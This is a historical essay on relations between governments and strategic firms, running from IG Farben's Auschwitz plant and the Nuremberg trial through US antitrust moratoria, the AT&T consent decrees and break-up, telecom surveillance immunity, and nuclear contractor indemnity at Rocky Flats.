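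The regime also used competition to discipline IG Farben. When the company was reluctant to expand synthetic fibre production as fast as officials wanted, five new regional firms, financed largely with public money, entered the business. In 1940 IG Farben executives argued for joining a scheme to expand aluminium production in Norway, partly because the state-owned Hermann-Göring-Werke might do so instead. A second supplier protects a buyer from being overcharged, but here it also meant that a firm risked losing business to a rival if it refused a government whose demands were becoming criminal.

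### The plant at Auschwitz

In November 1940 the economics ministry approved a further expansion of IG Farben's production of buna, a synthetic rubber, and told the company to choose a site in Silesia. Otto Ambros, its rubber expert, recommended Auschwitz. The location had coal, water and good access to raw materials, was hard for bombers from the west to reach, and was near a concentration camp. The tribunal concluded that the camp was an important consideration, though perhaps not the decisive one, and that the company planned from the beginning to use camp prisoners.

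IG Farben paid the SS, which ran Auschwitz, three reichsmarks a day for each unskilled prisoner and four for each skilled one. The prisoners received nothing. At first they had to walk six or seven kilometres to the building site each day. The company's managers considered this a waste of labour and demanded a camp next to the factory. The new camp opened in 1942 on the site of the village of Monowice. The SS guarded it and sent prisoners who could no longer work to the gas chambers at Birkenau.

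About 30,000 prisoners from the Buna-Monowitz camp died on the building site or in the gas chambers, according to the Fritz Bauer Institute. Although the factory made methanol from October 1943, it never produced buna. The company planned to start production in February 1945, but the Red Army arrived in January.

Heinrich Schuster, a survivor, testified that inmates told IG Farben foremen that people were collapsing at work because they were starving. The foremen passed this on to the camp administration and others, and the SS severely punished some of the prisoners who had spoken.

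In 1947 an American military tribunal put the company's managers on trial. It acquitted them all of planning aggressive war, but convicted nine of plundering property in occupied countries and five over slave labour. Their main defence was necessity, the claim that the state had left them no choice. The judges accepted that an order could excuse a defendant if it left him no moral choice, but not if he had gone beyond it or acted on his own initiative. The defence failed for Auschwitz because the company had asked for prisoners there. For other plants, the majority accepted that production quotas and fear had forced the managers to use slave labour.

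Judge Paul Hebert dissented about the other plants, saying that the company had cooperated willingly with the slave-labour system and that the whole managing board was guilty (Mazal Library, *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*).

IG Farben could be prosecuted, broken up and made to compensate forced labourers only because the Nazi regime had been defeated. Thirteen of the 23 defendants received prison sentences, the longest eight years, and all were free by 1951. Fritz ter Meer, whom the tribunal had convicted over Auschwitz, headed Bayer's board from 1956. The Allies had confiscated IG Farben's assets in 1945, and in 1952 its West German business was divided among BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and Cassella. Shareholders exchanged their shares for stock in the successors. In 1957, IG Farben's remaining legal shell agreed to pay 30 million Deutschmarks to former forced labourers, after one of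 them, Norbert Wollheim, had sued.

### The dispute over how much choice the company had

Buchheim and Scherner (2006) argue in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* that German firms kept ample room to plan their own production and investment. They write that even for war-related projects, the state generally respected freedom of contract and let firms choose among several kinds of agreement. The petrol contract fits this account, since the company had sought support for a process it already owned.

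Hayes thinks this describes only half of the system. Officials preferred inducements, but they also made examples of some firms. In 1934 they compelled firms to finance Brabag, a synthetic fuel company. In 1937 Göring overcame the steel industry's resistance to the seizure of its ore fields by threatening executives with the law on economic sabotage. Such seizures later became rare, possibly because firms complied to avoid them, so their rarity does not prove that firms felt free. Private records support this. In 1938 a leading steel executive apparently wrote that expropriation would be unavoidable if industry gave the state cause for complaint.

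Hayes also looks at projects that the state blocked. In 1939 the chemical firm Degussa wanted to build new sodium and hydrogen peroxide plants. Johannes Eckell, the official in charge of the chemical industry, refused the permits and materials for three years, and Degussa concluded that it had lost its lead in sodium to IG Farben. The episode shows how far officials could control a private firm. It also raises a suspicion of capture because Eckell had worked for IG Farben, though that does not prove his motive.

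Historians still disagree about how much the German state coerced business. Schanetzky notes in *Big Steel and World War II* that constraints tightened during the war, especially in occupied Europe, but that recent studies have found less coercion than historians often assumed. The evidence on fibres suggests an intermediate position. IG Farben could hesitate without its managers going to prison, but it would then face a subsidised competitor.

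The company made several decisions about Auschwitz and had more freedom in some than in others. Hayes believes it would not have built there, or so quickly, if its leaders had not feared losing their rubber monopoly. According to the tribunal, the choice of a site within Silesia was the company's. Neither pressure to build in the east nor fear of a competitor explains why managers negotiated for prisoners and then asked for a camp beside the factory.

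### Antitrust law suspended in Washington

American firms also received protection during the war, but it was temporary and some officials openly opposed it. Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, had been prosecuting large companies that were now making munitions. The companies complained to the War and Navy Departments that the cases interfered with production, and the departments took the complaints to President Roosevelt. He agreed to a moratorium on all or most antitrust matters, which ran from 20 March 1942 to 30 June 1945.

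O'Keefe, in *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI*, quotes two estimates of how many antitrust cases the wartime moratorium postponed. The journalist I. F. Stone wrote in 1943 that Arnold had lost 21 cases to the moratorium, including five against the chemical company du Pont and two against General Electric. A lawyer who joined the Antitrust Division a few years after the war recalled "something like twenty-five cases". The estimates are compatible, since the moratorium still had two years to run when Stone wrote.

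An antitrust case was supposed to stop only if the military departments found that it would hinder the war effort. But Stone reported that the Antitrust Division had to show the departments its draft indictments in a case about freight rates, and that they kept the charges from reaching a grand jury. The departments would let Arnold prosecute only labour leaders and others accused of using a strike to push rates up. Many of the officials making such decisions had come from the industries concerned or their law firms.

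This is better evidence of capture than most cases provide, because it includes a letter from the Secretary of War and the acting Secretary of the Navy. It isn't conclusive, because Stone was plainly on Arnold's side and a long trial really could have distracted managers whom the Army needed. In 1943 Arnold tried to indict Averell Harriman, the chairman of the Union Pacific railroad, for price fixing. The administration blocked the indictment in the name of national defence, and Arnold resigned.

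The moratorium only postponed cases. The government also suspended the statute of limitations, so companies could still be charged if the original deadline passed during the war. Afterwards, prosecutors brought many cases about cartels, price fixing and the foreign dealings of American companies. General Electric, for example, was indicted before the moratorium for a cartel with the German firm Krupp in tungsten carbide, a hard material used in cutting tools, and was convicted in 1948.

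### The rubber patents

Arnold got one major case through in March 1942, against Standard Oil of New Jersey, as part of the compromise that suspended the others. Documents in Mazal Library show that in 1929 Standard had agreed to leave the chemical business to IG Farben, which in turn would stay out of the oil business outside Germany. In 1937, as part of the arrangement, Standard gave IG Farben the rights and technical knowledge for butyl, a cheap synthetic rubber, while refusing to disclose the process to the US Navy and the British government.

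Standard repeatedly asked for the secrets of buna in return, but the German government would not let IG Farben share them. IG Farben did transfer its American buna patents to companies it had set up with Standard, so that the US government could not seize them as enemy property, but it withheld the know-how to use them. When Japan cut off most of America's natural rubber after Pearl Harbor, the United States had the buna patents without the German know-how.

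Standard protested that an antitrust suit would disrupt war production, but soon accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. It broke off relations with IG Farben and had to transfer the cartel's patents and the know-how for using them to the two jointly owned companies. For the duration of the war, these companies had to license the patents without royalties to anyone who asked. Ten defendants paid fines of $5,000 each. O'Keefe notes that Standard wanted to profit from the cartel, not to help Germany, although some politicians accused it of treason.

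American synthetic rubber production rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to roughly 750,000 tons in 1944. Compulsory licensing helped, since it let other manufacturers start without negotiating with Standard. But the government also paid for most of the factories, bought their output and organised the exchange of technical information. The decree could not supply German know-how that Standard had never received, so American engineers had to work much of it out themselves.

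### How wartime plants ended the aluminium monopoly

Before the war the Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa, was the only American producer of primary aluminium, meaning metal made from ore rather than scrap. The Justice Department sued it for monopolisation in 1937. Aircraft production then required far more aluminium than Alcoa could make. In 1940–41 the government lent money to Reynolds Metals, a maker of foil and other products, to build its first smelters.

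The government also built smelters through the Defense Plant Corporation, an agency that financed war factories. Alcoa designed and operated nearly all of them, because almost nobody else knew how. American aluminum output grew more than fivefold between 1939 and 1943, and by the end of the war the government owned over half of the country's smelting capacity.

In March 1945 an appeals court ruled that Alcoa was an illegal monopoly, with more than 90 percent of the market for new aluminium ingot. The court put off deciding on a remedy until the government had disposed of its own plants. The Surplus Property Act of 1944 directed officials to discourage monopoly when selling war factories and to consult the Attorney General about large sales.

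Alcoa was the obvious buyer for the government's aluminum plants, but officials ended its leases and instead leased, and later sold, plants to Reynolds and the industrialist Henry Kaiser. The plants sold for well under half of what they had cost to build. Each buyer received plants for both refining ore and smelting metal, so neither had to buy raw material from Alcoa. One refinery used a process Alcoa had patented. Alcoa agreed in 1946 to license the patents free of charge, while a court could still order the company broken up.

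By the end of the 1940s, Alcoa had about half of American primary aluminium capacity, Reynolds about 30 percent and Kaiser about 20 percent. In 1950 a judge refused to break up Alcoa, but ordered its principal shareholders to sell their shares in either Alcoa or its Canadian affiliate, which they also controlled.

The government could do this because it had already paid for the second and third suppliers to win the war. Persuading a newcomer to build a smelter from nothing would have been much harder, and Kaiser and Reynolds still needed cheap factories, public loans and electricity from federal dams. The result was an oligopoly in which the three firms usually charged the same price, but the government now had three suppliers, and Alcoa survived intact with its research staff.

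### Antitrust immunity after 1950

The moratorium had let military departments stop almost any antitrust case. In 1950, after the Korean War began, Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which allowed a narrower exchange. An official could ask competing companies to join a voluntary agreement for national defence, such as one to pool ships or share scarce supplies. Companies were immune from antitrust prosecution for what they did within an approved agreement.

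Only a Senate-confirmed official could make the request, after consulting the Attorney General and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and getting the Attorney General's approval. The government could later withdraw the request, but companies kept their immunity for what they had already done. Congress rewrote the rules in 1975, and the present version has stronger safeguards:

- The Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably do the job.
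- The government must publish the agreement, and both antitrust agencies monitor how companies carry it out.
- Companies have to keep records, including transcripts of their meetings.
- An agreement lapses after five years unless officials renew it.
- A company that claims immunity has to prove that it acted within the agreement.

The Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement operates under these rules. The oil industry tested the older and weaker ones.

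After Iran nationalised Anglo-Iranian in 1951, Britain's boycott removed Iranian oil from the market, and American companies had to help supply Europe. To do so, firms that the US government already suspected of running a cartel had to coordinate deliveries. The State and Interior Departments wanted to grant them antitrust immunity, while the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opposed it. President Truman hesitated because of the cartel investigation but finally agreed to the immunity, and nineteen American companies took part.

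The companies negotiated a clause exempting them from any requirement of the agreement that conflicted with their earlier obligations. O'Keefe does not say which obligations they meant, but the wording was broad enough to protect private arrangements that the government had not examined. The agreement ended in 1952, when Europe no longer needed it.

Prosecutors also had a security argument, because Aramco, the American consortium in Saudi Arabia, charged the US Navy more for oil than it charged France and Uruguay. In June 1952 Truman ordered a criminal investigation of seven oil companies, including Anglo-Iranian and Shell. He later reduced it to a civil case because the State Department wanted the major companies to join a consortium in Iran. The companies already had enough oil elsewhere and insisted on antitrust immunity before they would join. The Justice Department granted it under Eisenhower,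 although it was unclear whether the department had the power to do so outside the Defense Production Act. A company that the state urgently needs can therefore ask for more protection than the law provides.

The government drove a harder bargain in the Suez crisis. After Egypt nationalised the canal in July 1956, American oil companies formed a committee under the voluntary agreement to plan for a shortage. Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt that autumn, and the canal closed. Eisenhower would not let the committee start work until Britain and France were ready to withdraw. From the end of November until the canal reopened in spring 1957, the companies rerouted tankers and exchanged cargoes to get oil to Europe.

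In January 1957, during the emergency shipments, American producers raised the price of crude oil. The voluntary agreement gave them immunity for coordinating supplies, but not for fixing domestic prices. A Senate inquiry followed, and in 1958 a federal grand jury indicted 29 oil companies for conspiring to raise prices. A judge acquitted them all in 1960 because the government had not proved a conspiracy.

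## The Bell telephone monopoly in the United States, 1913–1984

The oil companies received antitrust immunity for particular emergencies, but the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) kept a near-monopoly for about seventy years, in peace and war, and the armed forces came to depend on it. In the mid-1950s AT&T and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, controlled 98 percent of America's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made more than 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment. Its research arm, Bell Laboratories, was probably the most productive industrial laboratory in the world.

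The government sued to break up this combination in 1949 and again in 1974. The Department of Defense opposed both suits. The first ended in a mild remedy, as the department wanted, and the second ended in a drastic one despite its opposition. Economists have therefore been able to measure what happened to innovation after each.

### From a letter to a regulated monopoly

After Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in the 1890s, independent companies built their own networks, and by 1907 they had nearly half of American telephones. AT&T bought many of these companies and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1909 it bought control of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company. In 1913 the Justice Department filed an antitrust suit over some of the purchases.

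On 19 December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, wrote to the Attorney General offering that AT&T would sell its Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independents use its long-distance lines. In return the government left the rest of the company alone. This letter, the Kingsbury Commitment, had no expiry date and left large gaps. AT&T did not have to connect its local exchanges with a rival's in the same city, so a shop that wanted to reach everybody still needed two telephones. AT&T could also go on buying companies that did not compete with it. In 1921 Congress allowed competing telephone companies to merge if a federal commission agreed, and the commission approved nearly all the mergers AT&T proposed.

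The federal government took control of the telephone and telegraph companies on 1 August 1918, towards the end of the First World War, and put the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, in charge. AT&T's managers stayed in their jobs, and the government guaranteed the company's dividend. Burleson introduced a charge for installing telephones and raised long-distance rates. State regulators objected, but the Supreme Court ruled that they could not stop him. The companies got their lines back a year later with higher rates, which they could blame on the government.

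The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and required interstate telephone rates to be just and reasonable. State commissions regulated local rates. Federal and state regulators generally let a telephone company recover its costs and earn a set return on its investment. This limited profits but also gave AT&T a reason to buy from itself.

Suppose Western Electric builds a telephone exchange for $1 million and sells it for $1.3 million to a Bell operating company, one of the subsidiaries that ran local service. If regulators allow a return of 7 percent, the operating company may earn $91,000 a year, instead of the $70,000 it could earn had it bought the exchange at cost, and Western Electric keeps a profit of $300,000. Subscribers pay for both the higher return and the profit. An outside manufacturer might sell the same exchange for $1.1 million, but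 the Bell System as a whole does better by refusing. No commission set Western Electric's prices, so regulators had to argue afterwards about whether an operating company had paid too much.

Paul Walker, an FCC commissioner who investigated AT&T in the 1930s, concluded that its accounting methods and its relationship with Western Electric kept costs far too high, according to Time's *Faults Found*. The FCC published his findings early because they had leaked to the industry, but told Congress that it had not yet adopted them. The FCC's final report in 1939 was milder.

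### Weapons work without a fee

During the Second World War, Bell Labs worked on about a thousand military projects, from tank radios to machines for scrambling secret messages, and had a major part in developing Allied radar (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*). In 1945 the Army asked it to study a guided missile that could hit high-altitude bombers. The project became Nike, which the Army began to deploy around American cities in the early 1950s. Western Electric was the prime contractor, Bell Labs designed the radar and guidance, and Douglas Aircraft built the missile.

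AT&T's most unusual obligation was running Sandia Laboratory in New Mexico, which engineered the non-nuclear parts of atomic bombs. The University of California ran the laboratory as a branch of Los Alamos and wanted to give it up. In May 1949, four months after the Justice Department sued to break up AT&T, Truman (1949) asked the company's president, Leroy Wilson, to take it over as "an exceptional service in the national interest".

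Wilson raised the suit when officials came to discuss the contract on 30 May, according to Sandia Lab News (2019). He also said he would prefer to take no profit or fee. His concern was reasonable, because the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a manufacturer that worked closely with a great laboratory, while the Justice Department was asking a court to separate Western Electric from Bell Labs.

A new Western Electric subsidiary took over Sandia on 1 November 1949, with 1,700 employees from the university. The government reimbursed all its costs and gave it a great deal of freedom. Several other companies ran weapons plants in this period, usually for a fee, but AT&T charged none. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988), a history published by Sandia, describes the no-fee arrangement as still in place. AT&T stayed until 1993.

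Because AT&T worked without a fee, it lacked the usual reason to inflate its bills, but it also had little reason to economise, since the government paid all its costs. The company benefited indirectly, because it became hard for a president to treat it as an ordinary defendant after asking it for such a large favour.

### The Pentagon and the first antitrust suit

The Justice Department's January 1949 suit accused AT&T of monopolising telephone equipment. AT&T's operating companies bought only from Western Electric, and AT&T refused to license patents to competitors or used the licences to control them. The department wanted the court to make AT&T give up Western Electric, which would be split into three competing manufacturers. The operating companies would then buy equipment through competitive bidding, and AT&T would license its patents at reasonable royalties.

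In early 1952, AT&T got the case frozen with the Defense Department's support, arguing that the Korean War required the company's full attention. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, AT&T lobbied for the case's dismissal. Attorney General Herbert Brownell invited the company to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury". Defense Secretary Charles Wilson (no relation to AT&T's Wilson) wrote to Brownell that separating Western Electric from the Bell System would be contrary to the nation's vital interests.

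In June 1954 AT&T sent the Justice Department a list of terms it could accept. The only important one was to license all its patents for reasonable royalties. Stanley Barnes, head of the Antitrust Division, had said a month earlier that such licensing was "only good window dressing", because Western Electric was too far ahead for competitors to catch up. But Barnes had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to settle them quickly. According to the website History of Computer Communications, his department was willing to leave Western Electric with AT&T but needed a concession to save face.

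The consent decree of 24 January 1956 went somewhat further than AT&T's list. The company had to license its existing patents to almost anyone free of charge and its later ones for reasonable royalties. It also had to stay out of every business except regulated telecommunications. Broadcasting Telecasting, a trade magazine, reported that AT&T had to sell Westrex, a maker of film sound equipment with annual sales of $16 million. AT&T, by then a $14 billion company, kept Western Electric.

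A House antitrust subcommittee investigated the settlement and in 1959 called it "devoid of merit". It blamed the Defense Department's lobbying and an Attorney General who had little will to pursue the case. Barnes told the subcommittee that confining AT&T to a regulated business was enough to prevent excessive prices and keep it from excluding other suppliers.

This comes closer to documented capture than most episodes in antitrust history. The Attorney General asked AT&T what would not hurt it, and the company's answer became the outline of the settlement. But the military did need Bell Labs, and the officials who protected AT&T may have believed they were choosing security over cheaper telephones. They did not have to show that Bell Labs would do worse work if Western Electric had a different owner.

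### What free patents achieved

The decree was far more useful than the House subcommittee expected, though not to telephone users. It opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents. About 58 percent of them were mainly useful outside telephony, because Bell Labs had done so much war work and basic research.

Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. An inventor who builds on a patented idea has to cite the patent even if the licence is free, so citations are a rough measure of follow-on invention. The economists compared 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949, when the suit began, with about 70,000 patents of other companies. Each of these matched a Bell patent in publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949.

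From 1949 to 1954 other companies cited the two groups about equally often. They then cited Bell's patents more often from 1955, when the terms of the settlement were becoming known, until around 1960, when most of the patents expired. Without the decree, each Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year from other companies. It received 0.020 more, an increase of 17 percent. Over six years that comes to about 570 additional citations for the older patents, or roughly 940 if all 7,820 patents responded in the same way.

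General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT already had access to Bell's patents through earlier agreements, and their citations of those patents did not increase. This suggests that the overall increase in citations came from the change in licensing, not from Bell's inventions becoming more useful anyway. Small, young companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70 percent of the increase. Their citations rose by 32 percent, compared with 6 percent for everyone else. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of sales and given better terms to companies with patents to trade, which newcomers usually lacked.

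Almost none of the increase came from telephony. A manufacturer could now copy a Bell telephone for free, but the Bell operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. A witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was rather useless without a market. Makers of measuring instruments or audio equipment had customers AT&T did not control, so free access to its technology was enough for them.

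The economists value the additional patents at up to $5.7 billion in today's dollars, but this assumes that nobody would have made any of the inventions without the decree. They also find that patenting by other companies rose by about 25 percent in fields where Bell had patents to license, compared with similar fields where it had none. This evidence is weaker than the citation evidence, because the difference began to appear in 1953, before AT&T had proposed any terms.

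After the decree, Bell Labs built on its own patents slightly less, but the total amount of work building on them still rose. Its staff grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. AT&T had little reason to cut research, because regulators let it recover the cost from subscribers and it could still charge for new patents. A company without a guaranteed income, such as an AI developer, might cut research if ordered to share its methods.

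### The transistor and the rubber cup

The 1949 suit affected AT&T's behaviour before it ended. Three Bell Labs physicists invented the transistor in 1947, and in 1952 the company began licensing the patents for a standard fee of $25,000, with training included. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later credited the suit with letting independent American chip makers get started. He directly linked Bell's liberal licensing to the departure of people such as Gordon Teal, who went to Texas Instruments, and William Shockley, who started a semiconductor company in California.

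Bell Labs also produced information theory, the solar cell and the Unix operating system, and contributed to the laser. Telephone subscribers funded this work through their bills, because the monopoly's operating companies gave AT&T a percentage of their revenue and part of that went to fundamental research. A company facing competition would probably not have spent as much on ideas that its rivals could use.

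AT&T was much less generous with access to the network. Its tariffs, which set the terms of service, forbade customers to attach anything the company had not supplied. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear a call. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948, and AT&T argued that the cup impaired the quality of service. The FCC took seven years to decide and sided with AT&T. In 1956 an appeals court overruled the FCC, holding that subscribers could use their telephones in any way that benefited them without harming the public.

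The Carterfone was a cradle that connected a telephone handset to a two-way radio, so that someone on a remote oilfield could talk to an office. AT&T threatened to cut off customers who used it. In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on equipment it had not made, but let it exclude equipment that actually harmed the network. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from it before connecting other makers' equipment. The FCC ended that requirement in the 1970s by letting manufacturers register products that met a technical standard.

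Badly made equipment could put dangerous voltages on a telephone line, but AT&T both judged that risk and sold competing equipment. A public standard protected the network as well as AT&T's ban on other companies' equipment had, and it let customers connect answering machines and modems from dozens of manufacturers.

AT&T sometimes held back its own inventions for similar reasons. A Bell Labs engineer built an answering machine in 1934, but management kept it secret for fear that people would make fewer calls if they might be recorded. *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) gives this example and also notes that Finns had mobile phones two years before Americans did, although Bell had developed much of the technology. The second example is less fair to AT&T, because the company had submitted a plan for a cellular network to the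 FCC in 1971 and the agency took about a decade to open the frequencies to commercial service.

### Why the second suit succeeded

By the 1970s AT&T had competitors in long-distance service as well as equipment. MCI sent calls between cities by microwave but needed AT&T's local lines to reach most customers. In November 1974 the Justice Department sued again. It accused AT&T of refusing to connect long-distance rivals and other makers' equipment, and of steering its operating companies' purchases to Western Electric.

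The trial began in January 1981, a few days before Ronald Reagan took office. His Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told a Senate committee that AT&T's network was the most important one serving the country's strategic forces. He had written to the Attorney General urging him to drop the suit. William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division, refused and promised to litigate the case "to the eyeballs". Baxter thought regulation was part of the problem, because a company whose local rates are held down by the state can make up the difference by shutting competitors out of a neighbouring market where it is allowed to charge more.

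O'Keefe writes that Reagan resolved the dispute in the Justice Department's favour. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) describes Baxter as resisting pressure to settle from the Pentagon and the administration. The two accounts are compatible if much of the administration wanted a settlement but the president declined to impose one. Either way, the military had less influence than in the 1950s, when the Attorney General shared its reluctance.

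AT&T agreed to a break-up on 8 January 1982, and it took effect at the start of 1984. The local operating companies became seven independent regional companies, nicknamed the Baby Bells. They had to give every long-distance company equal access and could not manufacture equipment. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The agreement also lifted the 1956 restriction on AT&T, so it could sell computers.

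This remedy left Western Electric and Bell Labs together, whereas the one the Pentagon had stopped in the first suit would have separated them. Weinberger was worried about the network, and the decree addressed this by requiring the regional companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, so the government could keep the coordination it wanted without keeping the monopoly.

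### Innovation after the break-up

Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which Bell had been active with closely related ones in which it had not. They used the patent office's narrow groups of inventions, such as methods for passing a mobile call from one radio mast to the next. They counted a group as affected if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974, and drew the comparison groups from the same broader category of technology.

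Patenting by American inventors followed similar paths in the affected and comparison groups from 1970 until the break-up was announced. From 1982 to 1990, it was an estimated 19 percent higher in the affected groups than expected from the comparison groups, with an uncertainty range of 7 to 31 percent. The increase amounts to about 1,065 additional patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all patents by American inventors.

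Companies other than Bell accounted for the whole increase, and 63 percent of it came from inventors or firms that had patented before. Many already had the necessary skills but lacked customers. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, and the number of American telephone equipment makers rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987. The 1956 decree had given outsiders the technology, but invention in telephony increased only after the break-up opened the market to them.

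Other changes at the time could explain part of this. Software became easier to patent in 1981, and the FCC had just loosened its rules on data services. But leaving out software and data patents only lowers the estimate to 16 percent. Telecommunications firms outside the Bell System also raised their research spending from about 4 to 6 percent of sales around 1983, which a greater willingness to file patents would not explain.

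The effect on Bell itself is harder to estimate, because there was only one Bell. The economists built a comparison company from the patent records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's record before 1982. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this comparison, a drop of 24 percent. But they filed about 16 more a year of the kind that other inventors cited most, against a level of roughly 42 a year before the break-up. IBM makes up almost half of the comparison for total patents, and the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day AT&T settled. If that encouraged IBM to patent more, the comparison overstates Bell's decline.

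### The case that America lost its technical lead

Critics of the break-up say that such studies measure the wrong things and that the government dismantled a national champion. Bell Labs could pursue a problem for twenty years because an integrated monopoly gave it a secure income, and the break-up ended that arrangement. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business and most of Bell Labs as a new company, Lucent. Lucent shrank drastically after the telecommunications crash of 2001, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and now belongs to Nokia of Finland. The United States no longer has a large maker of mobile network equipment. In 2020 Attorney General William Barr suggested that the United States might buy a controlling stake in Nokia or its Swedish competitor Ericsson to counter Huawei of China.

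The study does not refute this argument, because its data end in 1990. Patent counts are also a poor measure of discoveries such as information theory, which matter most to people who never pay for them. But Bell Labs did well in the first years after the break-up. AT&T's research budget rose from about $2 billion to $2.7 billion by 1988, and the laboratory spent about a tenth of its share on basic research. Work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 later earned four Nobel Prizes.

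Bell Labs declined steeply after AT&T chose to spin off Lucent and Lucent lent heavily to customers who could not repay it. The 1984 break-up made Bell Labs vulnerable to such events but did not make them inevitable. It also did not force the government to give up long-term research, which Congress could have funded directly from the federal budget instead of through telephone bills. The critics are right that nobody arranged to replace the monopoly's research money before taking it away.

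### Secret obligations

Regulators could at least examine AT&T's accounts, but no regulator oversaw what communications companies did for the intelligence agencies. In August 1945 the Army's codebreaking agency asked the main international telegraph carriers, Western Union, RCA and ITT, to keep supplying copies of telegrams now that wartime censorship was ending. Their lawyers doubted that this was legal, and the companies wanted protection. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured them that the Truman administration would not prosecute them, and his successor repeated the promise in 1949.

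The companies' only assurance lapsed when Truman left office in January 1953. They apparently never asked for another, but they kept handing over telegrams for 22 more years. The National Security Agency (NSA) took over the programme, code-named SHAMROCK, and copied messages without warrants. By the early 1970s its analysts were reading about 150,000 a month. The companies took no payment and did not check how the agency used the messages. The Defense Secretary ended the programme in May 1975, while a Senate committee under Frank Church was investigating the intelligence agencies. Church made it public that autumn over the Ford administration's objections.

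AT&T faced a similar problem in 1976, when a House subcommittee subpoenaed the letters in which the government had asked the company for help with warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. An appeals court twice declined to decide the matter and pushed the House and the department to negotiate.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a secret court to approve surveillance inside the United States. Companies that assisted were safe from lawsuits if they had either a court order or a written certification from the Attorney General or another authorised official that the law required no warrant. This exchange was workable because a company could protect itself by insisting on one of these documents.

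After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some communications without the court's approval, and several telephone companies helped. Qwest, a regional carrier, refused to hand over its call records because the agency would not go to the court, according to its former chief executive's lawyer. The New York Times revealed the warrantless interception in December 2005. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, then produced documents about a secret room in San Francisco to which the company sent copies of internet traffic, and customers sued. By this time, one of the Baby Bells had bought AT&T, its former parent, and taken its name.

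In July 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss the main case. Two years later Congress required courts to dismiss such suits if the Attorney General certified that the company had received a written request saying that the president had authorised the surveillance and officials had determined it to be lawful. Supporters argued that companies had acted in good faith after an attack and would hesitate to help in future if they faced ruinous damages. This is a better reason to make the government pay the damages than to stop the trials, which were the customers' best chance of learning what the companies had done.

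The Senate's intelligence committee had found that one of the requests relied on the White House counsel, instead of the Attorney General, to judge whether it was legal. The new law covered that request as well, so a company that had complied with it got the same protection as one that had complied with a properly approved request. Qwest gained nothing from its caution. The judge dismissed the customers' suits in 2009. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year.

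## Indemnity and safety in nuclear weapons plants and nuclear power since 1943

Congress protected the telephone companies from lawsuits after they had helped with surveillance, but nuclear contractors got their protection in advance because one accident could bankrupt any of them. The chemical company du Pont set the pattern in 1943, when it began building the Hanford plutonium works in Washington state for a profit of one dollar. The Army covered du Pont's costs and gave it an indemnity, a promise to pay damages for which the company would otherwise be liable.

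Four later arrangements relied on similar technology, and all gave companies some protection, but different people checked the work.

| Arrangement | Who pays after a serious accident | Who checks safety |
|---|---|---|
| American weapons plants | The government, almost entirely | The agency that orders the weapons, with an outside board since 1988 |
| US Navy reactors | The government | Naval Reactors, the office that also directs their design |
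| American power stations | Insurers, then all reactor owners jointly, up to a cap | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and, since 1979, an industry institute |
| Japanese power stations before 2011 | The operator, without limit in law, but with state help available | An agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power |

### Fires and leaks at Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, 16 miles north-west of Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. The Atomic Energy Commission, and from 1977 the Department of Energy (DOE), owned the plant, ordered the weapons and policed safety. Dow Chemical ran the plant until 1975 and Rockwell International after that. According to DOE's *Rocky Flats History*, the government reimbursed the companies' costs, paid them a profit based on subjective performance ratings and protected them from most financial risks.

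Plutonium shavings can ignite by themselves in air, so workers handled the metal through gloves fixed into sealed boxes. In September 1957 one of the boxes caught fire. The flames reached the exhaust filters, and plutonium escaped from the building. The DOE history mentions contamination inside the building and $818,600 of damage. A timeline by local campaigners, *Rocky Flats History* (2014), adds that contamination spread beyond the site and that nobody told the community about the fire until 1970.

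In 1959 staff at Rocky Flats found drums of radioactive waste leaking onto an open field, which the plant did not admit until 1970. Between those years, the National Safety Council gave the plant an award for almost 15 million working hours without a disabling injury. The count may well have been accurate, but it would have missed any harm from plutonium in the soil, which does not injure people on the day it leaks.

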